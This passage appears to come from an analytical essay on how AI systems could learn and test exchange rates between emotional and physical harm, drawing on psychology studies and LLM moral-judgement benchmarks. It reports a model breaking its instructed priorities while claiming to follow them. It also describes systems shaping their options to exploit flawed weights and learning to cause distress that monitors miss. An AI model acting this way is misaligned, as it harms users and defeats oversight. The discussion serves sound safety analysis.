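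The result could also depend on the order in which people reflect on the harms. David Sobel raised this problem for fully informed selves in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Someone who has lived through a year of severe distress may see a broken wrist differently from then on, and someone who had the injury first might reach a different view. Making the person forget each experience before the next would remove the effect of order, but then they would never know both harms at once.

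Order also matters in more ordinary reflection. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of trolley dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements even when the researchers encouraged them to think carefully first. The participants judged what an agent may do and reflected only briefly, so the study does not show that order would still matter after weeks of thought about how bad a harm is.

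The most serious practical objection is that whoever runs the reflection can steer it. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed how easy this can be in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), using a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the participants' moral opinions. When participants then went through their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and they often argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. A developer that preferred blunt medical answers could steer judges without such deception, by showing them a gripping account of late-stage cancer and a dull summary of what fear is like. Judges can at least complain about a one-sided reading list, but if a model predicts their reflection for them, the same bias can enter through its training data, where they will never see it.

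### Lasting damage from emotional and physical abuse

An informed judge would know how much damage each harm tends to do, and the evidence conflicts with the common belief that physical and sexual abuse harm children more than emotional abuse and neglect do. In *Assessment of the Harmful Psychiatric and Behavioral Effects* (2015), Vachon and colleagues describe this belief as widespread. They tested it on 2,292 children aged 5 to 13 who attended a summer camp for low-income families in the United States between 1986 and 2012. About half (1,193) had a well-documented history of maltreatment. They combined several informants' ratings of each child with the child's own reports of depression and other children's ratings of aggression and disruption.

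The different forms of maltreatment had equivalent effects, ranging from anxiety and depression to aggression and rule-breaking. A considerable strength of the study is that it did not depend on adults' memories of childhood. But emotional abuse that comes to official attention is probably worse than most, so the finding may not apply to milder cases.

In *Comparative relationships between physical and verbal abuse of children*, Bellis, Hughes and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about adults. They combined seven surveys in which a total of 20,687 people in England and Wales reported whether they had been abused before the age of 18 and how they had felt over the past two weeks. The researchers counted wellbeing as low if it was more than one standard deviation below the survey's average, and adjusted for deprivation, sexual abuse, domestic violence and other differences between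 the participants.

The odds of low wellbeing were 1.52 times as high among people who reported physical abuse alone (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.77) as among people who reported neither physical nor verbal abuse. They were 1.64 times as high after verbal abuse alone (1.44 to 1.87) and 2.15 times as high after both (1.90 to 2.44). After adjustment, 16.0% of people who reported neither had low wellbeing. Physical abuse alone added 6.4 percentage points and verbal abuse alone added 7.8. Both together added 13.1 points, slightly less than the sum of 14.2, so the result roughly fits a model that adds up harm weights.

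The surveys did not measure how severe the abuse was, how often it happened or how long it lasted, so they cannot show that a year of verbal abuse is as bad as a year of beatings. If the typical victim of verbal abuse heard insults every day for ten years and the typical victim of physical abuse was hit a few times, similar overall damage would mean that each insult did far less damage than each blow.

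Comparisons are more convincing when researchers ask the same people about each form of abuse. Rind and Rieger (2026), in *Associations between five forms of child maltreatment and depression*, pooled 81 such samples with 71,054 participants. The odds of depression were 3.42 times as high among people who reported emotional abuse and 2.68 times as high among those who reported physical abuse. In similar samples that measured the severity of abuse and depression, the correlation was .34 for emotional abuse and .20 for physical abuse. Rind and Rieger warn against interpreting these differences as causal. Most of the studies relied on adults' memories, different kinds of abuse often occur together, and some people may have been vulnerable to both abuse and depression from the start.

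Studies that compare twins or siblings can reduce the last problem. If one identical twin suffered abuse and the other did not, neither their genes nor the home they shared can explain a difference in their mental health. *Childhood Maltreatment and Mental Health Problems* (Baldwin et al., 2023) pooled 34 studies that used this method or others designed to isolate causes. Before adjustment, maltreated people scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on mental health problems than people who had not been maltreated. After adjustment, the difference was 0.31, so almost half of the apparent damage seems to have come from other causes.

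Emotional abuse was still more strongly associated with these problems than physical abuse was, but that estimate came from only three studies. According to the University of Bristol's *Childhood maltreatment linked with multiple mental health problems*, the researchers could draw no firm conclusions about particular types of abuse because few studies account for children who suffer several types at once.

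The ranking also changes with the outcome. *Differential Recall Bias, Intermediate Confounding, and Mediation Analysis in Life Course Epidemiology* analysed 10,325 Norwegian adults and found that psychological abuse was more strongly associated with poor mental health, while physical abuse was more strongly associated with poor general health in men. *Association of Child Maltreatment with South African Adults' Wages* found larger earnings losses after physical abuse. The table shows these results. Its first three rows give odds relative to people who did not experience that kind of abuse, the next two give regression coefficients, and the last gives the loss of wages.

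| Outcome | Emotional or verbal abuse | Physical abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Low wellbeing (Bellis and colleagues) | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| Never or rarely feeling close to others (Bellis and colleagues) | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| Depression (Rind and Rieger) | 3.42 | 2.68 |
| Poor mental health, Norwegian men | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Poor general health, Norwegian men | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Lost wages, South Africa | 7–9% | 12–14% |

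Emotional abuse, in the amounts children usually suffer, seems to be followed by about as much lasting damage to mental health as physical abuse, and perhaps more. A judge who gives emotional abuse little weight because "words don't leave scars" is making a factual mistake.

### What people prefer and how they feel

Something similar may happen with illness. Health economists often value a condition by asking members of the public to imagine it. In a time trade-off, someone might say that ten years with severe anxiety would be as good as eight years in full health, which implies that a year with severe anxiety is worth a fifth less to them than a healthy one. Researchers can instead ask people who have various conditions how happy or satisfied they are, and estimate how much each condition lowers their answers.

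Dolan and Metcalfe (2012), in *Valuing health*, compared preferences with subjective wellbeing as ways of valuing health. According to Dolan (2011), mental health is more closely related to happiness than pain or physical functioning is, yet people's stated preferences give the physical problems as much weight or more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would give up two of ten years of life to avoid severe anxiety, and the same to avoid difficulty walking. If anxiety lowers happiness by 0.9 points out of 10 and difficulty walking lowers it by 0.3, the two conditions are equally bad judged by preferences, but anxiety is three times as bad judged by happiness.

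One explanation is that people who imagine being unable to walk well focus on walking, while someone who has lived with the problem for years spends much of the day thinking about other things. Anxiety is harder to ignore because it consists partly of unwelcome thoughts. If this is right, the preferences contain a judgement error that many people would reject on reflection.

But people who want something that wouldn't make them happier need not be mistaken. A person who uses a wheelchair may be as happy as anyone and still strongly want to walk, because they care about being able to go where they like. Hausman (2008), in *Valuing health properly*, agreed with Dolan's criticisms of preference-based methods but denied that health states should be valued by their effect on wellbeing, or that subjective experience is the right measure of that effect. *Are subjective well-being measures any better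 than decision utility measures?*, another reply to Dolan, accepted many of the same criticisms but found no definitive evidence that the available measures of wellbeing are better.

Some of the gap may also come from the questionnaires. The EQ-5D, a common one, has four items on mobility, self-care, usual activities and pain, and only one on mental health, which covers anxiety or depression. *Subjective wellbeing versus utility* found that the EQ-5D was among the worst measures at explaining wellbeing, while the AQoL-8D, with much more psychological and social content, explained it fully. People may know quite well which lives would be unhappy if the description mentions what makes them so. The public also doesn't always neglect mental health on the EQ-5D. In the English values for its newer version, the pain item and the anxiety or depression item carry the greatest weights.

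### Why damage alone does not settle the weight

In the wrist example, Anna and Ben both recover completely, so both harms would score zero on any measure of lasting damage, however long Ben's distress lasted. The studies of abuse have the same gap, because they measure how people are doing years later and leave out what they went through as children. Measures of happiness could fill this gap if researchers collected them often enough.

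People may also care about consent, dignity and intention, which no measure of damage or happiness would capture. Suppose one woman loses a tooth in a boxing match she chose to enter, and another loses a tooth in an assault. Even if both recover equally well, many people would say that the assault was worse. They may only mean that it was more wrong. But some believe that losing control over one's own body is bad for a person in itself, so they would count that loss as part of the harm's severity.

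A secret recording separates the two views more clearly. Someone films a woman undressing, then destroys the film without showing it to anyone. She never finds out and suffers no distress or damage. A judge can say that she was wronged but is no worse off, or that the loss of dignity made her life worse even though she will never feel it. A designer can ask judges which they believe, but no follow-up study of the woman could show which is right.

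Evidence of damage is therefore more useful for questioning a weight than for replacing it. Suppose a system has learned that verbal abuse is a fifth as bad as physical abuse. The designer could show the judges the findings of Bellis and colleagues, along with the study's limits, and ask again. Judges who had assumed that insults do no lasting damage would probably revise their answers. Others might keep theirs because they give great weight to a child's pain and terror during a beating, a view the survey results do not contradict.

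### Concept creep and which period to learn from

What people count as harmful has changed within living memory. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam traced how psychologists had widened six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. They extended the concepts outwards to new kinds of case, so that "abuse" came to include emotional abuse and neglect. They also extended them downwards to milder cases. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated and deliberate attacks by stronger children, but psychologists later became less strict about repetition, intention and differences in power.

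Giving emotional harm more weight than people once did can be moral learning. During the First World War, many officers treated shell shock as cowardice, and hardly anyone today would want an AI system to learn the weight of fear from those officers' judgements. The studies of childhood abuse also support extending "abuse" to include emotional abuse, since it appears to do similar damage to physical abuse.

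The same trend can also be inflation, in which people call milder acts cruel without learning anything new about them. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a mix of blue and purple ones. As the blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Judgments of cruelty may shift in this way if serious cruelty becomes rarer. The evidence on lasting damage gives little support for extending the word to milder acts. Bellis and colleagues did not measure the severity of abuse, so their results can't show that mild or occasional insults do lasting harm.

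People can widen a concept such as abuse without changing the weight they give to the harm. Someone in 1980 and someone in 2026 might agree on how bad it was for a child that her father mocked her, but only the second might call it abuse. Answers are easier to compare across decades when the question describes what the person feels and leaves out labels such as "trauma" or "bullying".

Sometimes the weights change over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public's exchange rate for the broken wrist was 6 months of distress in 2000 and is 3 months now. The designer has good reason to learn from present judgements, because the people who hold them will live with the system. But recent judgements aren't necessarily right, and later generations may find ours as odd as we find the officers'. The designer could give today's judges the strongest reasons for both figures and see which one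 they choose. If they move to 3 months after learning how distress affects people, the change looks like learning. If they can give no reason for it, or return to 6 months after reading detailed descriptions of both harms, it looks more like inflation. In either case, the designer should date every judgement and repeat the survey every few years, so that the system does not keep the weights of 2026 permanently.

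### Ways of helping people reflect

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method of asking people which values they find wiser, called moral graph elicitation. A language-model chatbot first interviews each participant about how an AI system should answer a specific question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turns what the participant cares about into a "values card", a short statement of what to pay attention to when answering. One card covers whether the answer encourages the girl to make her own choice, and another covers whether it helps her find people with more life experience.

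Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their votes form the moral graph, in which each link runs from one value to another that people consider wiser for the same question. The method uses specific cards because people who vote for a word like "freedom" or "tradition" may mean quite different things by it.

The researchers tested the process on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people had not voted their value the wisest. Participants also said they gained a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had identified these people as experts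 in advance. This is encouraging for harm weights, because people who have lived through severe distress may be too few to outvote everyone else.

However, people can feel well represented without having reached their reflective view. The chatbot also drafts the cards, and a friendly one could leave people satisfied while nudging them all in the same direction. The graph also doesn't contain exchange rates. It could show that people think it wiser to attend to a patient's fear than to get quickly to the facts, but not how many weeks of fear are as bad as an illness. A designer could adapt the method by asking judges to explain their exchange rates and others to vote on which explanation is wiser.

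For harm weights, a more direct procedure has four parts:

1. **Inform.** Judges read about both harms in equal detail, including accounts from people who have had both, the evidence on lasting damage and its limits. The materials don't mention the exchange rate the team expects.
2. **Show judges their own answers side by side.** Nadia would see that her answers about ankles conflict with her answer about distress. Direct comparison can reverse people's choices, as it did in the experiment with two simultaneous boxcars, so the screen should present the conflict neutrally.
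3. **Allow revision.** Judges can change any answer or leave the conflict unresolved, and they say why. The team should check that every answer on the screen matches the original record, since Hall and colleagues' participants often defended answers they had never given.
4. **Retest later.** Judges answer again after several weeks without seeing their earlier answers. This shows whether the change lasts once the stories have faded.

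### A before-and-after test

Suppose a system has learned from people's first answers that a broken wrist is as bad as 3 months of distress. To test that figure, a team could recruit 600 new judges and have each answer 12 comparisons. Two groups of 200 would then go through the procedure, one reading about the distress first and the other about the injury first. A control group of 200 would spend the same time on unrelated reading. Everyone would answer the comparisons again the same day and four weeks later.

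To guard against steering, the team also prepares two sets of reading materials, one written by people who expect distress to gain weight and the other by people who expect it to lose weight. The team gives each set to half of each reading group, so it can compare the effects of the materials as well as of order.

With 200 judges each, the groups are large enough to detect important differences. Suppose the natural logarithms of the judges' exchange rates have a standard deviation of 0.8, and each judge's 12 answers provide 2 units of information. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then √((0.8² + 1/2) × 2/200) ≈ 0.107, which gives a 95% margin of error of a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.107) ≈ 1.23. If 40 people in each group fail to return after four weeks, the margin rises to a factor of about 1.26.

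The team should decide in advance what would count as failure. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they are reasonable ones:

- The learned weight fails if it differs from the exchange rate four weeks after reflection by more than a factor of 1.5.
- If the two orders or the two sets of materials lead to rates that differ by more than a factor of 1.5, the test has not found a single reflective weight. The team should then report a range.
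- If more than half of the change disappears within four weeks, the judges were probably responding to vivid stories.
- If fewer than three quarters of the judges who changed their answers say that the new ones are closer to what they really think, the team can't treat the change as the correction of an error.

Here are some invented results, in months of distress per broken wrist:

| Group | First answers | Same day | Four weeks later |
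|---|---|---|---|
| Read about distress first | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Read about the injury first | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated reading | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The learned weight of 3 months fails the test because it is 1.58 times the reading groups' average after four weeks, which was about 1.9 months. The order of reading made little difference, and most of the change lasted. The control group's answers hardly changed, so answering the same questions again doesn't explain the change in the reading groups. A system that had used the judges' errors about sleepless nights to correct its estimate to 1.5 months would have passed, because 1.9 is only 1.27 times 1.5.

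Even so, the average could be 1.9 months because some judges moved to 1 month while others stayed near 3.6. The team should therefore check how each judge's answer changed, in case reflection increased their disagreement.

The team should also test the system on comparisons that never came up during the reflection, such as a burn against months of grief. They would record the system's predictions beforehand and check them against the judges' answers four weeks later. Suppose the system gets the wrist comparison right but predicts the burn and grief comparison no better than a system trained only on people's first answers. Then it has learned a correction for one question, and the team has no grounds for trusting its other weights.

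## Using the weights in a system, and what goes wrong when they are off

Suppose a system has learned that a broken wrist is as bad as 3 months of severe distress, but people, on reflection, equate it with 1.5 months (both numbers are invented). When the system has to choose between causing a broken wrist and causing n months of distress, it picks the distress if n is below 3. That is the right choice when n is below 1.5, but when n is between 1.5 and 3, the system picks the worse harm.

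### The cost of a wrong exchange rate

If the durations are spread evenly from 0 to 12 months, n falls between 1.5 and 3 in 125 of every 1,000 decisions. Each of these mistakes adds harm equal to n/1.5 − 1 wrists. The added harm rises from zero at 1.5 months to one wrist at 3 months, so it averages half a wrist and totals 62.5 wrists. A system with the right rate would still cause harm equal to 937.5 wrists in the same 1,000 decisions, because it has to pick one of the two harms each time. The wrong rate therefore adds about 7%.

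For a learned rate L, a reflective rate R and durations from 0 to M months, where M is larger than both rates, the average loss per decision is

(L − R)² / (2RM)

Halving the error, so that the system learns 2.25 months, cuts the loss to a quarter. If the system instead overrated distress by a factor of two, learning a rate of 0.75 months, the loss would be a quarter of that from underrating it by the same factor. These results depend on the range of durations. If durations ran only from 0 to 4 months, the original system would choose wrongly in 375 of 1,000 decisions.

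The loss is much larger if the system can shape its own options. Suppose it manages a waiting list for therapy, saves money for every week a patient waits, and in each case has an alternative that would cause a broken wrist. It will make each patient wait just under 3 months, the longest wait that its weights still rate as less bad than the injury. Nearly every decision is now wrong, and each adds harm equal to almost one broken wrist, twice the earlier average for a mistake. The total loss is nearly 1,000 broken wrists instead of 62.5. Halving the error in the weights now only halves the loss, so it helps less than before.

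Like the waiting-list system, a language model generates its own options. It can word an answer about a mole in thousands of ways. If its training also rewards something else, such as short answers, it may settle on a wording that causes as much fear as the weight it gives to emotional harm allows.

### What language models do when harms conflict

A correct weight helps only if the system follows it. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow stated priorities among harms. They used 90 dilemmas, 15 in each of six categories: trolley problems, medicine, scarce resources, animals, conflicts between people, and choices among humans, animals and robots. Ten models from seven companies answered them, first without guidance and then with an ordered list of priorities.

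*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated dilemmas for other kinds of AI agent, scores agents against ranked lists of priorities. One list, called "utility", puts reducing harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Another, called "dual-process", puts avoiding direct physical harm to a human above reducing the total number of humans harmed, and then does the same for animals and robots. Two further lists add harm to the AI agent itself. The scoring turns each ranking into weights so far apart that a lower priority can hardly ever outweigh a higher one. In one example with two rules, the weights are 200 and 1.

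Without guidance, nine of the ten models behaved most like the dual-process list. All ten pulled a lever in over 90% of runs when doing so would save five people but kill one. When saving the five meant pushing someone, nine of the models did nothing in more than half the runs, even if their instructions required the push. They were even less willing to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs.

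Singh and colleagues call a case "uncorrectable" if the model picks the wrong action by the list's standard both before and after it receives the list. The share of such cases ranged from 14.0% for Mistral Small 24B to 27.4% for Command-R 7B. In one such case, the instructions put humans above robots, but Command-R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. The reason in its output was that the robots could help rescue humans later.

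Some of this resistance is welcome. Most people also think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge, and a model that harvested organs whenever instructed to would be dangerous. Singh and colleagues say that their results don't support letting users override safety behaviour. The maintenance worker case is more worrying, because the model broke the rule while claiming to follow it.

The models preferred the dual-process list over the utility list especially strongly in medical dilemmas, which also had the highest share of uncorrectable cases (31.0%). The preference was weaker in dilemmas about conflicts between people, such as whether to intervene in an assault. Singh and colleagues suggest that models are more flexible when the physical stakes seem lower. The dilemmas that mix humans, animals and robots don't fit this explanation well, because the preference was also strong there but they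 were the easiest to correct.

The benchmark has no rules about distress, so it doesn't show how models treat emotional harm. If the explanation about physical stakes is right, instructions might change how a model treats distress more easily than how it treats injury. A developer who stated new weights for both could then get an exchange rate between them that matched neither the old weights nor the new ones.

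The paper also concludes that models obey bans more reliably than they compare amounts of harm, which would be a problem for harm weights. It cites higher scores on the dual-process lists than on the utility lists, but warns that scores on different lists are not comparable. The results within the dual-process lists are better evidence, because models easily satisfied the ban on personal harm and differed mainly in how well they minimised the number of humans harmed. All ten models were small or medium-sized, and larger ones may behave differently.

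### Whether models notice a change in the harm

A system that weighs harms correctly must also respond when the amount of harm changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They compared how 374 people and four models rated the scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones.

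| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Starting a rumour that a colleague used to be a sex worker → a teacher | −3.14 → −1.85 | −3.85 → −3.38 |
| Shaking a baby until it has brain damage → shaking a doll until its battery dies | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
| Leaving children in a car on a hot day for two hours → two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

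Across all 30 scenarios, rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Ratings from Centaur, a model trained on millions of answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original wording (.99) but much less on the reworded scenarios (.53), so a test with only familiar scenarios would have missed the problem.

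The four models are now old, and some of the reworded scenarios are absurd. But the case of the children in the car still raises a concern about the wrist example, where the answer depends entirely on a duration. A developer should check that a system's answers change as n goes from a week to two years. The result is also a reason not to fill gaps in human judgement data with a model's answers.

Models can also respond to things that shouldn't matter. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotional content to moral situations and found that it reversed up to 20% of models' yes-or-no verdicts. People showed no such systematic shift, and more capable models were less susceptible. A model with this weakness might weigh the same two harms differently depending on whether the user sounds frightened or calm.

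The answer also depends on which question the developer asks. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes varied in severity, for example from a shove to a beating that causes fractures, and the culprit ranged from a stranger to a family member. The researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would report it.

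The models favoured reporting more as the crime became more severe and less as the culprit became closer. Closeness strongly affected their predictions of what people would do, with little effect on their judgments of what was right. Their own decisions stayed near those judgments. The paper treats the gap between the models' predictions and decisions as a possible misalignment, which is debatable, since many people who would protect a guilty brother wouldn't want an adviser to recommend it. The gap means that a model's prediction of how people weigh fear against injury is not evidence of how the model itself will weigh them.

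*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found similar mismatches in earlier models. It used 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers, each labelled with factors such as whether the harm was avoidable or required personal force. Larger models agreed with people more often overall, but they gave the individual factors quite different weights than people did. A model that reaches the same verdicts as people on one set of dilemmas, but for different reasons, may disagree with them on the next dilemma.

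### Exchange rates inferred from a model's own choices

A developer can estimate a model's exchange rate between emotional and physical harm with the method in *Utility Engineering*. The paper showed models pairs of outcomes in both orders and fitted logarithmic curves to their choices. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

For harms, the developer would offer choices between N broken wrists and M months of distress. Suppose the fitted badness is 0.8 × ln(N) + 1.1 for wrists and ln(M) for distress (these numbers are invented). One broken wrist is then as bad as e^1.1 ≈ 3 months of distress. Ten are as bad as about 19 months, or only 1.9 months each, so the developer has to test the quantities that the system will face. The exchange rate can also be infinite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*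 notes that this happens when a model gives no weight to the good or harm used as the unit. If a model ignored distress, no number of months would be as bad as one broken wrist.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, built a scale of harm for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Qwen compared 22 harmful acts in pairs, from delaying someone's non-urgent help by ten minutes to causing a hundred deaths, and a Bradley–Terry model reproduced the direction of 98% of its preferences. The researchers also built a scale for the importance of goals. Together, the two scales explained over half of the variation in Qwen's choices between doing harm and giving up a goal, in conflicts that the researchers had held back. A harm scale can therefore help predict decisions that were not used to build it.

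None of the 22 acts causes months of distress, but a developer could add some that do. The wording would also need to change. Items such as threatening to reveal someone's affair describe an act, so the model may be ranking wrongness as well as severity.

A consistent scale doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of the choices it had held back, but found that these preferences did not act as incentives when the models did other tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted value to over 60% of open-ended questions, but not to the rest. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that a single stable dollar scale could not reproduce models' numerical judgements, so the format of the question matters for models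 as it does for people.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries changed with the context in which the models were deployed. A developer who measures an exchange rate of 1.5 months in a bare questionnaire should therefore measure it again inside the medical assistant, and check whether the assistant's answers trade fear against illness at a similar rate.

### Harm labels and developers' policies

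Safety training data could in principle carry harm weights. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) labels questions and answers with 19 categories of harm, including physical and psychological harm, and with three levels of severity. Minor harm is slight, short-term and reversible without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, may harm individuals severely and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and requires national or international resources.

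These levels can't supply an exchange rate between emotional and physical harm. Anna's wrist needs a doctor, which points towards "moderate". Ben's distress points towards "minor" if he recovers without treatment, even if that takes many months. The definitions also mix how badly each person suffers with how many people suffer, so a single death could rank below a milder but widespread harm. Other datasets don't distinguish emotional from physical harm. According to *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), the 11 categories of HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts, include physical harm but not psychological harm. Some emotional harm presumably falls under its category for hate, harassment and violence.

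Developers recognise both emotional and physical harm. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists physical and psychological impacts as separate dimensions, alongside economic and societal impacts and effects on individual autonomy. *Risk of What* argues that AI safety should prioritise physical and psychological harm over other kinds. Listing both is a reasonable start, but it doesn't specify how much fear is worth causing to prevent an illness.

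Policies on the most serious risks concentrate on physical and economic damage. In a framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as biological and cyber attacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Making ten million people miserable for a month would not meet that definition. OpenAI treats such problems separately. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide risk to its standard safety tests.

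That division makes sense for deciding whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. It is less helpful for everyday answers, where a model weighs small amounts of both kinds of harm millions of times a day.

### Acting on a range, asking, and setting limits

The learned rate may be wrong, so a system can use a range of rates, as it can when judges disagree. It can then ask the person affected only when n falls inside the range. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) cites work on such decisions, known as preference robust optimization.

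The range has to account for systematic error as well as chance variation. The range from 300 answers, 2.3 to 3.8 months, accounted only for chance variation. After correction for the distress that judges miss, it was 0.9 to 2.4 months. Both ranges are 1.5 months wide, so the system asks equally often with either, but only the corrected one contains the reflective rate.

More simply, the developer could set a fixed limit, forbidding the system from causing more than one month of severe distress, whatever its weights imply. The table compares these rules in the invented example, for 1,000 decisions and a reflective rate of 1.5 months. It assumes that people answer correctly when the system asks, and that a system that shapes its options avoids having to ask.

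| Rule | Wrong decisions | Loss (wrists) | Times it asks | Loss if it shapes its options (wrists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate of 3 months | 125 | 62.5 | 0 | almost 1,000 |
| Range of 2.3 to 3.8 months | 67 | 17.8 | 125 | about 530 |
| Range of 0.9 to 2.4 months | 0 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Rate of 3 months, limit of 1 month | 42 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

The limit works well here because one month happens to be close to the reflective rate. With a limit of one day, the system would choose a broken wrist over a week of distress. Setting limits on both harms can also leave the system with no permitted option. For example, it may be forbidden to cause a fracture or more than a month of distress, but have to choose between a fracture and two months of distress. The developer then needs a fallback, such as referring the decision to a person.

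To protect individuals, the limit also has to apply to each person. Rosen and colleagues describe a standard method in which an agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a fixed bound. This bound limits only the average, so if it allows one month of distress per patient, the system can satisfy it by causing eleven patients no distress and a twelfth a whole year of it.

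Asking the person who will suffer the harm respects differences in values, but that person can still make mistakes. David, who registers only half of the distress he reads about, could choose the outcome he would regret. The system should therefore describe both harms before it asks. Some people, such as unconscious patients, can't answer, and some questions cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If a user asks about a mole and the system replies, "Would you like to hear the worst possibility?", the question frightens the user before they hear any answer. The system could ask for such preferences before there is any bad news.

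### Monitoring for harm that moves

A system that underrates distress will tend to reduce injuries by causing more distress, and its own measure of total harm will fall. In an invented example, a service causes 10 broken wrists and 20 months of distress in its first month, and 5 broken wrists and 30 months of distress in its second.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Total at 3 months per wrist | 16.7 wrists | 15 wrists |
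| Total at 1.5 months per wrist | 23.3 wrists | 25 wrists |

The developer should therefore track each kind of harm separately. If one falls while the other rises, the developer can calculate how much of one the system has traded for the other. Here the system prevented 5 broken wrists but added 10 months of distress, or 2 months per wrist. The developer can then ask people whether they would accept that trade, without relying on the learned weights.

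Distress is harder to count than physical harm because it may not be directly observable, as CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* points out. Automated monitors have trouble with it too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested how well AI models understand risks when they act as assistants that see what the user sees. The models understood physical harm fairly reliably, but psychological harm was often their second-weakest category, after sexual harm. In the simulated crises of *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of models' harmful responses came in the early stages, when people expressed distress indirectly rather than in recognisable keywords.

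A monitor that always missed half of the distress would record 10 months and then 15, so the developer would still notice the increase. But the share it misses could grow if the developer trains the system to keep the monitor's count low, because the system may learn to cause the kinds of distress that the monitor overlooks, such as quiet dread instead of angry complaints. A better check is to contact a random sample of users some weeks later, ask how many nights they lay awake worrying, and keep their answers out of the system's training.
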